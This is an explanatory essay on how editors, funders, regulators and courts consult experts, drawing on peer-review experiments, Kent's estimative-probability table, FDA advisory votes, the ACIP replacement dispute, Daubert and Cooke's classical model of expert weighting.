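With *r* at 0.18, the foundation would need 14 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. It uses between four and five, which gives a reliability of 0.50. The Cancer Society would need eight to reach 0.75. Replacing a few erratic reviewers would not help much, because reviewers' stable habits accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

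### Can disagreement be healthy?

Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed roughly 15 percent more than general panel members, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. An editor who picks referees with different skills wants them to notice different things, so this disagreement need not count against the specialists.

NeurIPS reviewers noticed different things in the same papers. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, used an AI model to break the reviews of 298 papers from the 2021 experiment into separate points. Only about a third of the points that one committee's reviewers raised also came up on the other committee. A single reviewer raised about a fifth of all the issues that the two committees found in a paper.

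This is a good defence of disagreement within a committee, where the area chair can combine the reviewers' different points, but it is weaker for disagreement between committees, because a paper normally gets only one. The hospital isn't helped if a physiologist who would have caught the false assumption on page six was on the other committee.

If every paper has a right answer, disagreement also sets a minimum on how often committees are wrong, because whenever two committees split, one of them has made a mistake. The 2014 committees split on 26 percent of papers, so their error rates averaged at least 13 percent. A truly borderline paper, though, may have no right answer. The experiment doesn't show how far above 13 percent the average was, because the committees could also have been wrong together. If each made mistakes on 15 percent of papers, independently of the other, they would split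 on 2 × 0.15 × 0.85, or about 26 percent. If they shared some mistakes, their error rates could be much higher and the table would look the same. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references, and so agree perfectly without learning anything about the science.

Discussion can produce similarly empty agreement. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Members of each panel had persuaded one another, and different panels had settled on different answers. An official who sat in on only one panel would have seen near-consensus.

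Liu and colleagues found that a criticism was no more likely to hold up when both committees had made it. Their AI checker compared reviewers' criticisms with the text of 101 papers and judged that the papers clearly refuted 18 percent of the concrete ones. However, the checker saw only the final versions of accepted papers. Authors may have been especially quick to fix a problem that both committees raised, and the checker would then have marked a correct criticism as false. Agreement between committees may therefore be better evidence that a criticism is correct than this result suggests.

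### Drawing lots

If reviewers can weed out weak proposals but cannot rank the strong ones, a funder could stop asking reviewers to rank the strong ones. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications* reports that Pier and her co-authors recommend a partial lottery, in which reviewers eliminate the weaker proposals and the funder chooses among the rest at random.

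Choosing some papers by an open lottery would make it harder to mistake luck for merit. Cortes and Lawrence worry that employers judge young researchers by their papers at top conferences, even though a different committee would have rejected about half of those papers. They also argue that if reviewers must make mistakes, the mistakes should vary, since otherwise reviewers would always reject the kinds of work they misunderstand. A partial lottery would only partly protect such work, because the work would have to get past the same reviewers before entering the lottery.

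A lottery throws away whatever the reviewers know about the papers in it. In 2014 the two committees accepted 22 of the same papers, about twice as many as if they had chosen at random, so a draw among all submissions would waste a lot of information. A draw among close calls would waste much less, but it would also settle fewer disagreements. When Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting disagreements in which an area chair had marked the decision as close, the disagreement rate fell only from 23 to 16 percent.

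A lottery makes most sense when there are more good candidates than places. The editor's problem with the dosing formula is different, because whether infants clear the drug as the authors assume is a question of fact. She would do better to ask someone who knows about infants' kidneys for a third report than to toss a coin.

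## How do editors and officials misread the experts they consult?

Suppose the editor finds a specialist in infants' kidneys, who writes that the assumption on page six "may well fail" in babies under six months. His report is careful and correct, but the editor can still make a bad decision based on it. She may misunderstand what he means, give weight to the wrong features of his report, alter it before the authors see it, or overrule it for reasons unrelated to the medical question.

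### A "fair chance" of success

In February 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, that a CIA plan to land about a thousand Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro had "a fair chance of ultimate success". *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) describes how differently people understood those words. David Gray, the officer who wrote them, meant them as a warning, in the sense that a C is a fair grade. He later said the chiefs had put the odds at about three in ten. David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, thought the plan should have worked. President Kennedy came to believe the chiefs had endorsed it, and after the invasion failed at the Bay of Pigs, he wondered why nobody had warned him.

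Kennedy's reading was natural. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* describes a poll by the forecasting company Good Judgment in which people put a number on "fair chance". Answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent, with a median of 60, twice the 30 percent Gray said he meant. Gray gave his figure some fifteen years after the invasion failed, so hindsight may have lowered it. But within weeks of the failure, McNamara said he had known the chiefs thought the plan was unlikely to work.

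Officials also quoted the phrase "fair chance" without its conditions. It appears in the last of seventeen conclusions in the chiefs' memo, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume X, Cuba*. Just before it, the chiefs wrote that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. They also wrote that they knew the exiles' fighting quality only from second- and third-hand reports, and they wanted a team of officers to go and look. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, they were judging a landing near the port of Trinidad, so by April anyone who cited the "fair chance" was citing odds for a different plan. An editor can make the same mistake by relying on a report about a formula that the authors have since revised.

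### Kent's table of odds

The CIA had already run into this problem ten years earlier. In March 1951 its Board of National Estimates approved a report saying that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". Kent (1964), a member of the Board, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the Board had in mind. He said about 65 percent, which jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

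Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded by attaching numbers to a few standard phrases.

| Phrase | Probability | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

They reserved "possible" for events whose odds analysts could not estimate, and wanted no adjective in front of it. Under these rules, the kidney specialist's "may well fail" gives no indication of how likely failure is, though he obviously meant to give one.

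Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the poets, accused him of bogus precision and argued that many readers would miss the exact meaning however carefully analysts chose their words. Kent admitted the second point. The poets mostly won, and in KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), the former CIA analyst Kenneth Pollack recalls a firm rule against using numbers to explain probability.

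Later experiments suggest that the poets were right about readers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90 percent. David Budescu and co-authors found that people reading sentences from its reports tended to interpret such terms as probabilities closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, even when they had the definitions. Their interpretations were closer to the panel's when the numbers appeared beside the words. A glossary at the back, which some of Kent's supporters wanted, would therefore probably have helped less than writing "probable (about 75 percent)" in the text.

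### Answers to a different question

An editor can also misread a report because she and the referee have different ideas of what she asked for. Glonti, Boutron and colleagues (2019), in *Journal editors' perspectives on the roles and tasks of peer reviewers*, interviewed 56 editors of biomedical journals. Most said that a referee's main purpose was to help authors improve the paper, not to filter it out. Yet most also gave a lot of weight to the referee's recommendation to accept, revise or reject, particularly when they doubted their own ability to judge the paper. There was no common understanding of what these recommendations meant, so a referee who chooses "major revisions" may want the paper revised or may be politely rejecting it.

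Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2015), in *The most important tasks for peer reviewers evaluating a randomized controlled trial*, asked 203 people who had refereed clinical trials to rank 36 tasks by importance. The referees ranked checking the trial for bias first, but only 5 percent of editors clearly asked for this in their instructions. Editors most often requested a recommendation on publication, which only 21 percent of the referees ranked among the most important third of tasks.

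The 5 percent figure probably exaggerates the mismatch. Chauvin and colleagues did not count vague requests, such as a request to assess the study's quality, which a competent referee would take to include checking for bias. Still, a referee who gets only a vague request has to guess what to check. If the dosing paper's favourable referee thought his job was to improve the derivation, he may have said nothing about infants' kidneys only because nobody had asked him about them.

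### Longer reports look better

An editor who can't judge what a review says may judge it by how thorough it looks. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested this at the 2022 NeurIPS conference. They took ten reviews averaging 268 words and padded them to an average of 755 without adding anything useful, by repeating the form's headings, restating the summary in other sections and pasting in the paper's abstract. They randomly assigned 458 people, none of whom had handled the papers at the conference, to rate either an original or its padded version on a seven-point scale.

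The padded reviews scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73. Raters gave the padded reviews higher marks for understanding the paper and much higher marks for covering everything a review should, where the gap was 0.83 on a five-point scale. The 124 raters who had served as area chairs, the conference's editors, favored the padded reviews less strongly but still rated them 0.39 points higher.

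Some of the editors whom Glonti and colleagues interviewed like a referee's report to open with a summary of the manuscript, because it reassures them that the referee has read and understood the paper. But a summary proves little, since anyone can copy an abstract.

Length may still be a sensible clue in ordinary reviewing, since a referee who has found six problems needs more words than one who has found none. Goldberg and colleagues mention research in which published papers that had received longer reviews later received more citations. The raters seem to have kept trusting length in the trial, where it no longer meant anything. They had no decision to make, so the trial does not show how often padding changes the decision on a paper.

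Authors are poor judges of their referees because they favor those who recommend acceptance. Goldberg and colleagues compared reviews that other people had rated about equally, and found that authors rated the reviews 4.65 on average when they recommended accepting the paper and 3.24 when they recommended rejecting it. So if the researchers who wrote the dosing paper complain that the hostile referee is incompetent, the editor should look for the specific mistake they say he made and ignore the rest of the complaint.

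These biases also weaken some of the evidence on how to improve refereeing, because many trials of training and mentoring used editors' ratings to measure the quality of reviews. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* questions whether such ratings are valid. A course that taught referees only to write longer reviews might look like a success. The ratings still have some value, because in an older study that Goldberg and colleagues cite, editors tended to give higher ratings to reviews that reported more of the flaws researchers had put in an invented manuscript.

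### Weighing the referee's fame

Editors can also overrate referees who have published a lot. Card and DellaVigna (2020), in *What Do Editors Maximize?*, matched submissions at four leading economics journals to the citations they later received. Referees' recommendations predicted citations well, and editors followed them closely. But editors gave significantly more weight to referees with many publications, whose recommendations predicted citations no better than those of other referees.

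Among papers with the same referee recommendations and the same editorial decision, those by highly published authors went on to receive more citations. An editor who wanted only to maximise citations would therefore have accepted more of their papers. Referees and editors may hold well-known authors to a higher standard. Or well-known authors may attract more citations than their papers deserve, in which case editors would be right not to favour them. We cannot tell from citation counts alone which explanation is correct.

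### Following referees who do not agree

Kravitz, Franks and colleagues (2010), in *Editorial Peer Reviewers' Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, examined 5,881 reviews of 2,264 manuscripts that the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* sent out between 2004 and 2008. Reviewers' agreement on whether to reject a paper was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.11. Overall, 28 percent of reviews recommended rejection. If those recommendations had been distributed at random, about 43 percent of papers would have had no reviewer recommend rejection, and 5 percent would have had every reviewer recommend it. The actual figures were 48 and 7 percent.

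| Referees' recommendations | Manuscripts | Editors rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None to reject | 1,080 | 20% |
| Divided | 1,027 | 71% |
| All to reject | 157 | 88% |

So a single vote to reject usually led to a paper's rejection, even though another set of referees might well not have cast it. Kravitz and colleagues conclude that editors gave the recommendations considerable weight despite scant agreement among reviewers. That may be unfair to the editors, who also read the referees' comments, which the study did not examine. A referee who voted to reject may have pointed out a flaw that the editor could then see for herself. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* (Jackson, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2011), a later paper that Kravitz co-wrote, found that papers the journal published were cited more than those that appeared elsewhere, at 1.6 times the group's average compared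 with 1.1. But publication in a better-known journal can itself attract citations. Referees also agree more at some journals than at others. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* found substantial agreement at a German medical journal.

The most useful finding for an editor is that some referees are harsher than others. One referee's recommendations on two different papers were more strongly correlated (0.23) than two referees' recommendations on the same paper (0.17). An editor who receives a vote to reject should therefore consider how often that referee votes to reject.

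Suppose, with invented figures, that a harsh referee rejects 80 percent of bad papers and 50 percent of good ones, while a lenient referee rejects 40 percent of bad papers and 5 percent of good ones. If half of all papers are bad, a rejection by the harsh referee raises the chance that the paper is bad to about 62 percent, while a rejection by the lenient one raises it to about 89 percent. Journals already have the records an editor would need to tell these two referees apart.

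### Editing the report

Editors sometimes change what a referee has written before passing it on. *Journal policies and editors' opinions on peer review* reports a survey of 322 editors in ecology, economics, medicine, physics and psychology. Of these, 91 percent named at least one situation in which editors at their journal could alter a report, with or without the referee's permission. Few of their journals had an official policy on altering reports.

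Most of the reasons editors have for changing referees' reports are good ones. About 85 percent of editors would allow changes to remove offensive language, and 83 percent to remove inappropriate remarks about an author's sex or age. Many would correct spelling, delete the name of a referee who had signed an anonymous review, or take out comments meant only for the editor. One medical editor removes excessive requests to cite the referee's own papers.

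Disagreeing with the referee's recommendation is a much worse reason to edit a report, but 8 percent of editors considered it acceptable to do so without the referee's permission, and another 11 percent with it. The survey measured what editors considered acceptable, not how often they edited reports, and only about a fifth of the invited journals took part.

If the editor softened "may well fail" to "may need further discussion", the authors would not know how serious the specialist's doubt was and might leave the assumption alone. Any other referee who saw the report would also think that an expert on infants' kidneys had raised only a minor point.

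### Overruling the report

An editor may understand a referee's report and still decide against it. The editors in the study by Glonti and colleagues insisted that referees only advise them on the decision. They were largely open about also considering how many submissions they had, what their readers wanted and the journal's strategy. Kravitz and colleagues' figures give some idea of how often editors overrule referees. Editors rejected about 219 of the 1,080 papers that no referee wanted to reject, and did not reject about 18 of the 157 that every referee wanted to reject. Some of the 219 had only lukewarm support, however, because the study counted referees who asked for major revisions as favourable.

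Overruling experts is often reasonable. McNamara said he believed the Cuban invasion was the best chance the United States would get to overthrow Castro, even though he knew the chiefs thought it would probably fail. The chiefs' military expertise did not settle whether a three-in-ten chance of success was worth taking, because that was a political question. A drug regulator that departs from its advisory committee's vote may also have reasons that fall outside the committee's expertise.

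The decision does harm when other people mistake it for the experts' verdict. If the editor rejects the dosing formula because she has already published two papers on the subject this year, the authors may conclude that the mathematics is wrong. If she accepts it despite the kidney specialist's objections because paediatricians are asking for a formula, the hospital committee will assume that the specialists were satisfied. She could prevent the first mistake by giving the authors her reason in a sentence, but to prevent the second she would have to publish that sentence with the paper.

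### Catching the mistake in time

The simplest remedy for vague words is to ask for a number, but numbers do not make a decision easy. In April 2011, Barack Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95 percent, the agency's deputy director said about 60, and teams assigned to argue the sceptical case went as low as 30 or 40. Obama reportedly said that the discussion had produced "not more certainty but more confusion".

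Friedman takes this as a sign that officials did not know how to use the estimates. In 1951 the phrase "serious possibility" had hidden a spread nearly as wide, but Obama could at least see from the numbers that his advisers disagreed. He could then have asked whether the disagreement mattered. If a raid was worth ordering at any probability above 25 percent, say, every estimate was high enough to justify it. The editor can do this too. If she needs to be 83 percent confident before publishing, and her referees say 60 and 75, she should not publish the formula as it stands, whichever of them is right. Friedman also reports that explicit probabilities make decision-makers more cautious about risking lives and resources, though that does not mean their judgments are more accurate.

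Kravitz and colleagues and Glonti and colleagues both suggest that journals ask referees only for strengths and weaknesses, not for a recommendation. This would suit an editor who can judge the weaknesses herself, but one who cannot follow page six would lose the part of the report she finds easiest to use. She would do better to replace the recommendation with narrower questions, such as how likely the assumption is to fail in infants, how sure the referee is that the derivation is valid, and what the authors could do to change his mind.

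Referees could catch many misreadings if they saw how the editor had interpreted their reports. In the survey of editors, 82 percent said they shared decision letters with all the reviewers, and 79 percent said they shared the reports. A referee can therefore often discover that an editor has misunderstood or altered his words, but usually only after the decision. Before deciding, the editor could send the kidney specialist a two-sentence summary of what she thinks he means and ask whether it is right.

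Publishing referees' reports would help the people who later rely on the review. The hospital committee could read the specialist's objection for itself, and an editor would find it harder to alter a report if the referee could look up the published version. But referees might become more guarded. Only four editors in the survey, about 1 percent, said their journals published reports and decision letters.

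NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) announced a pilot meant to expose misreadings before the decision. Area chairs write a short summary of the reviews before authors reply. In it, the chair tells the authors that the paper is heading for acceptance, that it is heading for rejection unless the reviewers have grossly misread it, or, most often, which concerns they must answer. Reviewers see it too, so they can protest before the decision if the summary omits their main objection. An AI system could draft the summary, but the chair would still need to check it against the reviews.

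The scheme is weak when the chair's summary omits an important concern, because NeurIPS tells chairs that authors need not worry about concerns the summary leaves out. If a chair who knew nothing about kidneys listed the notation on page three but omitted the assumption on page six, the authors would have no reason to mention infants. The decision would then depend on whether the specialist read the summary and objected.

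Chairs have a strong incentive to summarize reviews carefully and on time. Those who are late cannot see the reviews of their own papers, and those who write demonstrably poor summaries risk having their own submissions rejected or being banned from future conferences. But someone has to judge which summaries are poor, and in the padding experiment even experienced area chairs gave higher marks to reviews that were longer but no better. It would be safer to ask each reviewer whether the summary left out an objection that should decide whether the paper is accepted.

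## How well do expert panels serve governments and courts?

A dosing formula that every hospital in a country might use could well go before both a journal and a government panel. The panel's members read the same evidence as the journal's referees would, but they also meet to discuss it. A kidney physiologist can explain the objection about infants to a statistician, who can work out how much it would change the doses. The panel usually gives a joint answer, often by vote, so the official in charge does not have to reconcile two reports she cannot follow. US law also requires most federal panels to meet in public, so outsiders can see when an official overrules one.

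But discussion can fail to bring out what members know. In a 1985 experiment, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose a student president. Each student received only some of the facts in the best candidate's favour, so a group had to pool its facts to recognise him. Most groups talked mainly about what everybody already knew and chose someone else. A panel could miss the point about infants' kidneys this way if only one member has read about them. A senior or confident member can also sway the others. In the grant-review experiments described earlier, discussion made members of each panel agree with one another but did not bring different panels closer to agreement.

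The official often picks the panel too, and she may choose people who will endorse the formula whether or not it is sound.

### How often the FDA overrules its advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not have to follow its advisory committees. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, compared 298 votes on drugs from 2010 to 2021 with what the agency had done by November 2022. It had acted in line with 262 of them, or 88 percent. Whether its departures were more often stricter or more lenient than the committees advised depends on when they are counted.

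| New drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved despite a negative vote | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |
| Not approved despite a positive vote | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |

The later count leaves out eight votes that a second vote replaced. After a year the FDA looks slightly stricter than its advisers, but it later approved most of the drugs it was holding back, so by the end it looks more lenient. Half of the approvals that followed a negative vote took more than 700 days, compared with 74 days after a positive one, so the agency may often have had evidence that the advisers never saw. It rarely asked them to reconsider. Only eight drugs had a second vote, and the FDA approved all eight. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency, attributes this reluctance to a wish to avoid outside scrutiny,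 but vote counts can't establish the motive, and saving time is another plausible one.

The 88 percent figure also doesn't measure how much influence the advisers have, because they may persuade the FDA or just predict what it was going to do anyway. The agency also decides which drugs they see. Committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021, and the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6 percent in 2021.

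About half the voters at FDA advisory committee meetings between 2017 and 2021 were temporary members. If the FDA were appointing them to get the recommendations it wanted, they should agree with it more often than permanent members do. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports that the temporary members' recommendation matched the agency's decision at 87.5 percent of meetings and the permanent members' at 80.7 percent, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

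### Aducanumab

The best-known departure concerns aducanumab, Biogen's antibody for Alzheimer's disease. It clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen stopped two identical trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. When it added later data, it found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22 percent more slowly than those on placebo. The other trial still showed no benefit.

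In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether it could reasonably treat the successful trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. The agency still approved the drug in June 2021, using accelerated approval, which allows a company to show an effect on something reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The FDA accepted the reduction in amyloid as that effect. It had not asked the committee whether it should, and one of its officials had said at the meeting that the agency was not using amyloid in this way.

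Three advisers resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, called the decision "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". He also co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues, which criticizes the agency, though anyone can check its counts against public records. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials, and few people ever took the drug. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the follow-up trial the FDA had required. It said it was moving the money to other Alzheimer's treatments and had no new concerns about safety or effectiveness.

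Nobody found out whether aducanumab works. A related antibody, lecanemab, later slowed decline by 27 percent in a large trial, which lends some support to the FDA's view that reducing amyloid would probably help patients. That result does not make the advisers wrong, because they had judged whether the evidence in front of them was good enough. The advisers voted in public, so doctors and insurers knew that the panel had not supported the approval.

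### Replacing the US vaccine panel

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines. Most private insurers must cover the vaccines the committee recommends. On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, removed all 17 members and said he would choose their replacements.

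In its announcement, the health department said the aim was to restore public trust, and complained that the previous administration's appointments would have prevented the new one from appointing a majority until 2028 (HHS, 2025). In a *Wall Street Journal* article reposted by HHS, Kennedy called the committee a rubber stamp and said it had never recommended against a vaccine. He cited a congressional investigation, which found that four of the eight members who voted on guidelines for a rotavirus vaccine in 1997 had financial ties to companies developing rival vaccines. He blamed members' "immersion in a system of industry-aligned incentives and paradigms", and did not think most of them were corrupt.

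That last argument is worth taking seriously because it raises Goldman's worry about a bias shared by a whole field, but the evidence for it is weaker. ACIP withdrew its recommendation of that same rotavirus vaccine in 1999, and in 2016 it voted against using a nasal flu vaccine. CIDRAP's *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements* noted that Kennedy's statement detailed no conflicts among the members he was removing. The head of the American Public Health Association called the removals a "coup", and the president of the American Medical Association warned that preventable diseases could return faster, as epocrates reported.

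The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and on 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy suspended 13 of Kennedy's appointments and all the votes the new panel had taken. Federal law requires advisory committees to be fairly balanced, and Murphy found that only six of the fifteen members appeared to have meaningful experience in vaccines, "even under the most generous reading" (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026, *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*). He also blocked a cut in the number of routine childhood vaccines, which the CDC had made in January without putting it to the panel.

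Retsef Levi, one of the suspended members, objected that a judge was not qualified to assess their qualifications (quoted in tdefender, 2026, *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*, a newsletter from a group that opposes the ruling). But Murphy did not need to judge any claim about vaccines. He could check whether a member had worked on them, which a layperson can find out. This check detects missing expertise but not bias, and Kennedy had accused the old panel of bias, so each side could be right about the other's experts.

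Robert Malone, another appointee, defends Kennedy in *ACIP Goes Back to Court* (Malone and Malone, 2026). He and his co-author point out that the Biden administration replaced the members of two scientific committees at the Environmental Protection Agency in 2021, and that a court rejected a claim that doing so broke the same law. The precedent supports a secretary's power to replace a panel, but it does not show that the new members are good.

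The government has appealed only against the block on appointments. At a hearing on 6 October 2026, Chief Judge David Barron said that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed that block, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). *Has a mRNA Influenza vaccine entered the NVICP?* (thevaccinecourt, 2026), from a personal newsletter, reports that the court's docket showed no decision by 10 November. ACIP has not met since December 2025 and is next scheduled to meet in February 2027. The health department is seeking nominations for new members. The FDA has approved a new type of flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over. Private insurers do not have to cover it because no panel has voted on it.

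Staggered terms normally stop any one administration from choosing a whole panel at once. On this view, the rule Kennedy described as an obstacle protected whoever relies on the panel later. The drawback is that staggered terms would also preserve any shared bias for years.

### Judges as gatekeepers

In American courts each side pays its own experts, and the judge decides which of them the jury may hear. The older test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a murder defendant wanted to call an expert on an early lie detector that measured blood pressure. The appeals court refused because the technique had not gained general acceptance in its field. Under *Frye* a judge only has to find out what specialists think, but he first has to choose which specialists count, and those who operate lie detectors for a living will probably accept the technique.

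The Supreme Court replaced this test in federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. Judges must now assess for themselves whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid. The justices suggested asking whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether it has passed peer review, how often the method gives wrong answers, and whether the field accepts it. Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting in part, wrote that he was "at a loss to know what is meant" by calling a theory falsifiable, and suspected that some judges would be too.

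Rule 702 requires expert testimony in federal courts to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Some judges had been leaving these points for the jury to weigh, so an amendment that took effect in December 2023 states that the party calling the expert must first convince the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets every requirement. Several states still use the older *Frye* test, under which an expert's methods must be generally accepted in the relevant field.

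Sophia Gatowski and colleagues (2001) tested Rehnquist's suspicion in *Asking the Gatekeepers*, a survey of 400 state trial judges. Most judges supported the gatekeeping role. When interviewers asked them to explain how they would apply each criterion, 82 percent showed a clear understanding of general acceptance and 71 percent of peer review, but only 6 percent of falsifiability and 4 percent of error rates.

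The survey is 25 years old, and a judge might apply an idea sensibly without being able to explain it. But the two criteria that judges understood are the ones that let them rely on other people's judgment. A judge who understands only those two is applying something close to *Frye* plus a check for peer review, and peer reviewers missed about two-thirds of the errors in the planted-error tests.

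Judges can also appoint their own experts, though they seldom do. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was handling thousands of federal lawsuits over silicone breast implants, appointed four scientists from different fields after asking a separate group to suggest candidates. Two years later the four scientists reported that the evidence did not show that implants caused the diseases at issue in the lawsuits. Neither side had chosen them, so a jury had less reason to suspect that they had decided on their conclusion in advance.

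### Delphi and the forecasting tournaments

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to keep a dominant member from swaying a panel. The experts don't meet, and each answers a question anonymously. A moderator sends everyone a summary of the answers, usually with reasons, and the experts revise their answers. After a few rounds, the moderator takes the median or another average.

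In an early trial, RAND asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and they moved much closer together over the later rounds. Nobody learned the right answer, so the trial measured the experts' agreement but not their accuracy.

In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments that measured accuracy. Delphi did better than averaging separate answers in 12 studies and worse in two. It did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one. Many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, so the results may not carry over to specialists. An earlier review by Fred Woudenberg was more sceptical and concluded that Delphi reaches consensus mainly through pressure to conform. An expert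 who sees that the median is far from her own figure may move towards it without having learned anything.

An official cannot tell from any of this whether her experts were good in the first place. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent some two decades collecting about 28,000 predictions from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. On average, their predictions were little more accurate than giving every outcome the same chance, and less accurate than simple statistical rules. The experts whom the media consulted most tended to be less accurate than the others, which is a good reason not to choose a panel by fame. But Tetlock's questions were hard and often about events years away, so his results give little reason to distrust a pharmacologist on kidneys.

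Discussion had better results in a later forecasting tournament, which an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned some to work alone and others in teams. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that teams were 23 percent more accurate than individuals in the first year. Unlike most government panels, these teams kept receiving scores as the outcomes became known, which probably made it harder for a confident but inaccurate member to dominate.

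### Cooke's classical model

An official who needs an answer this year cannot wait for a forecasting tournament. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed a quicker way to score experts. Scientists have since used his "classical model" to advise on subjects including volcanoes and nuclear safety.

The analyst first writes seed questions from the experts' own field, choosing ones whose answers the analyst knows and the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three values. She thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the true answer lies below the first, a 50 percent chance that it lies below the second and a 95 percent chance that it lies below the third. Her values divide the possible answers into four bands, to which she has given probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent. If she is well calibrated, the four bands should contain about 1, 9, 9 and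 1 of the true answers to 20 questions.

Let *p* stand for those four probabilities and *s* for the shares of true answers that actually fell in each band. The analyst measures the mismatch as

D = Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

If the expert is well calibrated, 2*N*D approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, where *N* is the number of questions. Her calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

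An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges so wide that they are useless, so Cooke adds a score for information. If *r* is the share of the question's whole plausible range that each band covers, then

information = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*)

Cooke's classical model gives experts a higher information score for narrower estimates. For a quantity that could lie anywhere from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 20, 40 and 60 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles scores 0.56, while one who gives 35, 40 and 45 scores 1.76.

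An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score multiplied by her information score, or zero if her calibration score falls below a cutoff. Here is an invented panel of three experts who answered 20 seed questions, with a cutoff of 0.05.

| Expert | True answers in each band | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 79% |
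| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 21% |
| C | 5, 6, 5, 4 | 0.0009 | 1.76 | 0.002 | 0 |

C gives the narrowest ranges, but on nearly half the questions the truth lies outside them. Suppose the three experts also estimate how quickly infants clear the drug, and their estimates imply chances of 30, 60 and 90 percent that the dosing formula is unsafe. The panel's answer is 60 percent with equal weights and 36 percent with Cooke's weights.

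Researchers dispute whether Cooke's weights improve on equal weights, because weights that fit the seed questions well may fail on new ones. Robert Clemen (2008) tested this on 14 panels by leaving out one seed question at a time and predicting it from the rest. He found no significant advantage for Cooke's weights. Cooke replied that leaving out a question favours the experts who did badly on it, which biases the test against his method.

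Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) ran a larger test in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. They used 33 later studies, setting the weights on 80 percent of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. Cooke's performance weights beat equal weights in 26 studies. But they scored both methods by calibration times information, the same product that sets the weights, and the advantage came from information. The performance-weighted answers were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was only about three-quarters as high. An official who mostly fears that the true answer will fall outside the panel's range might reasonably prefer equal weights.

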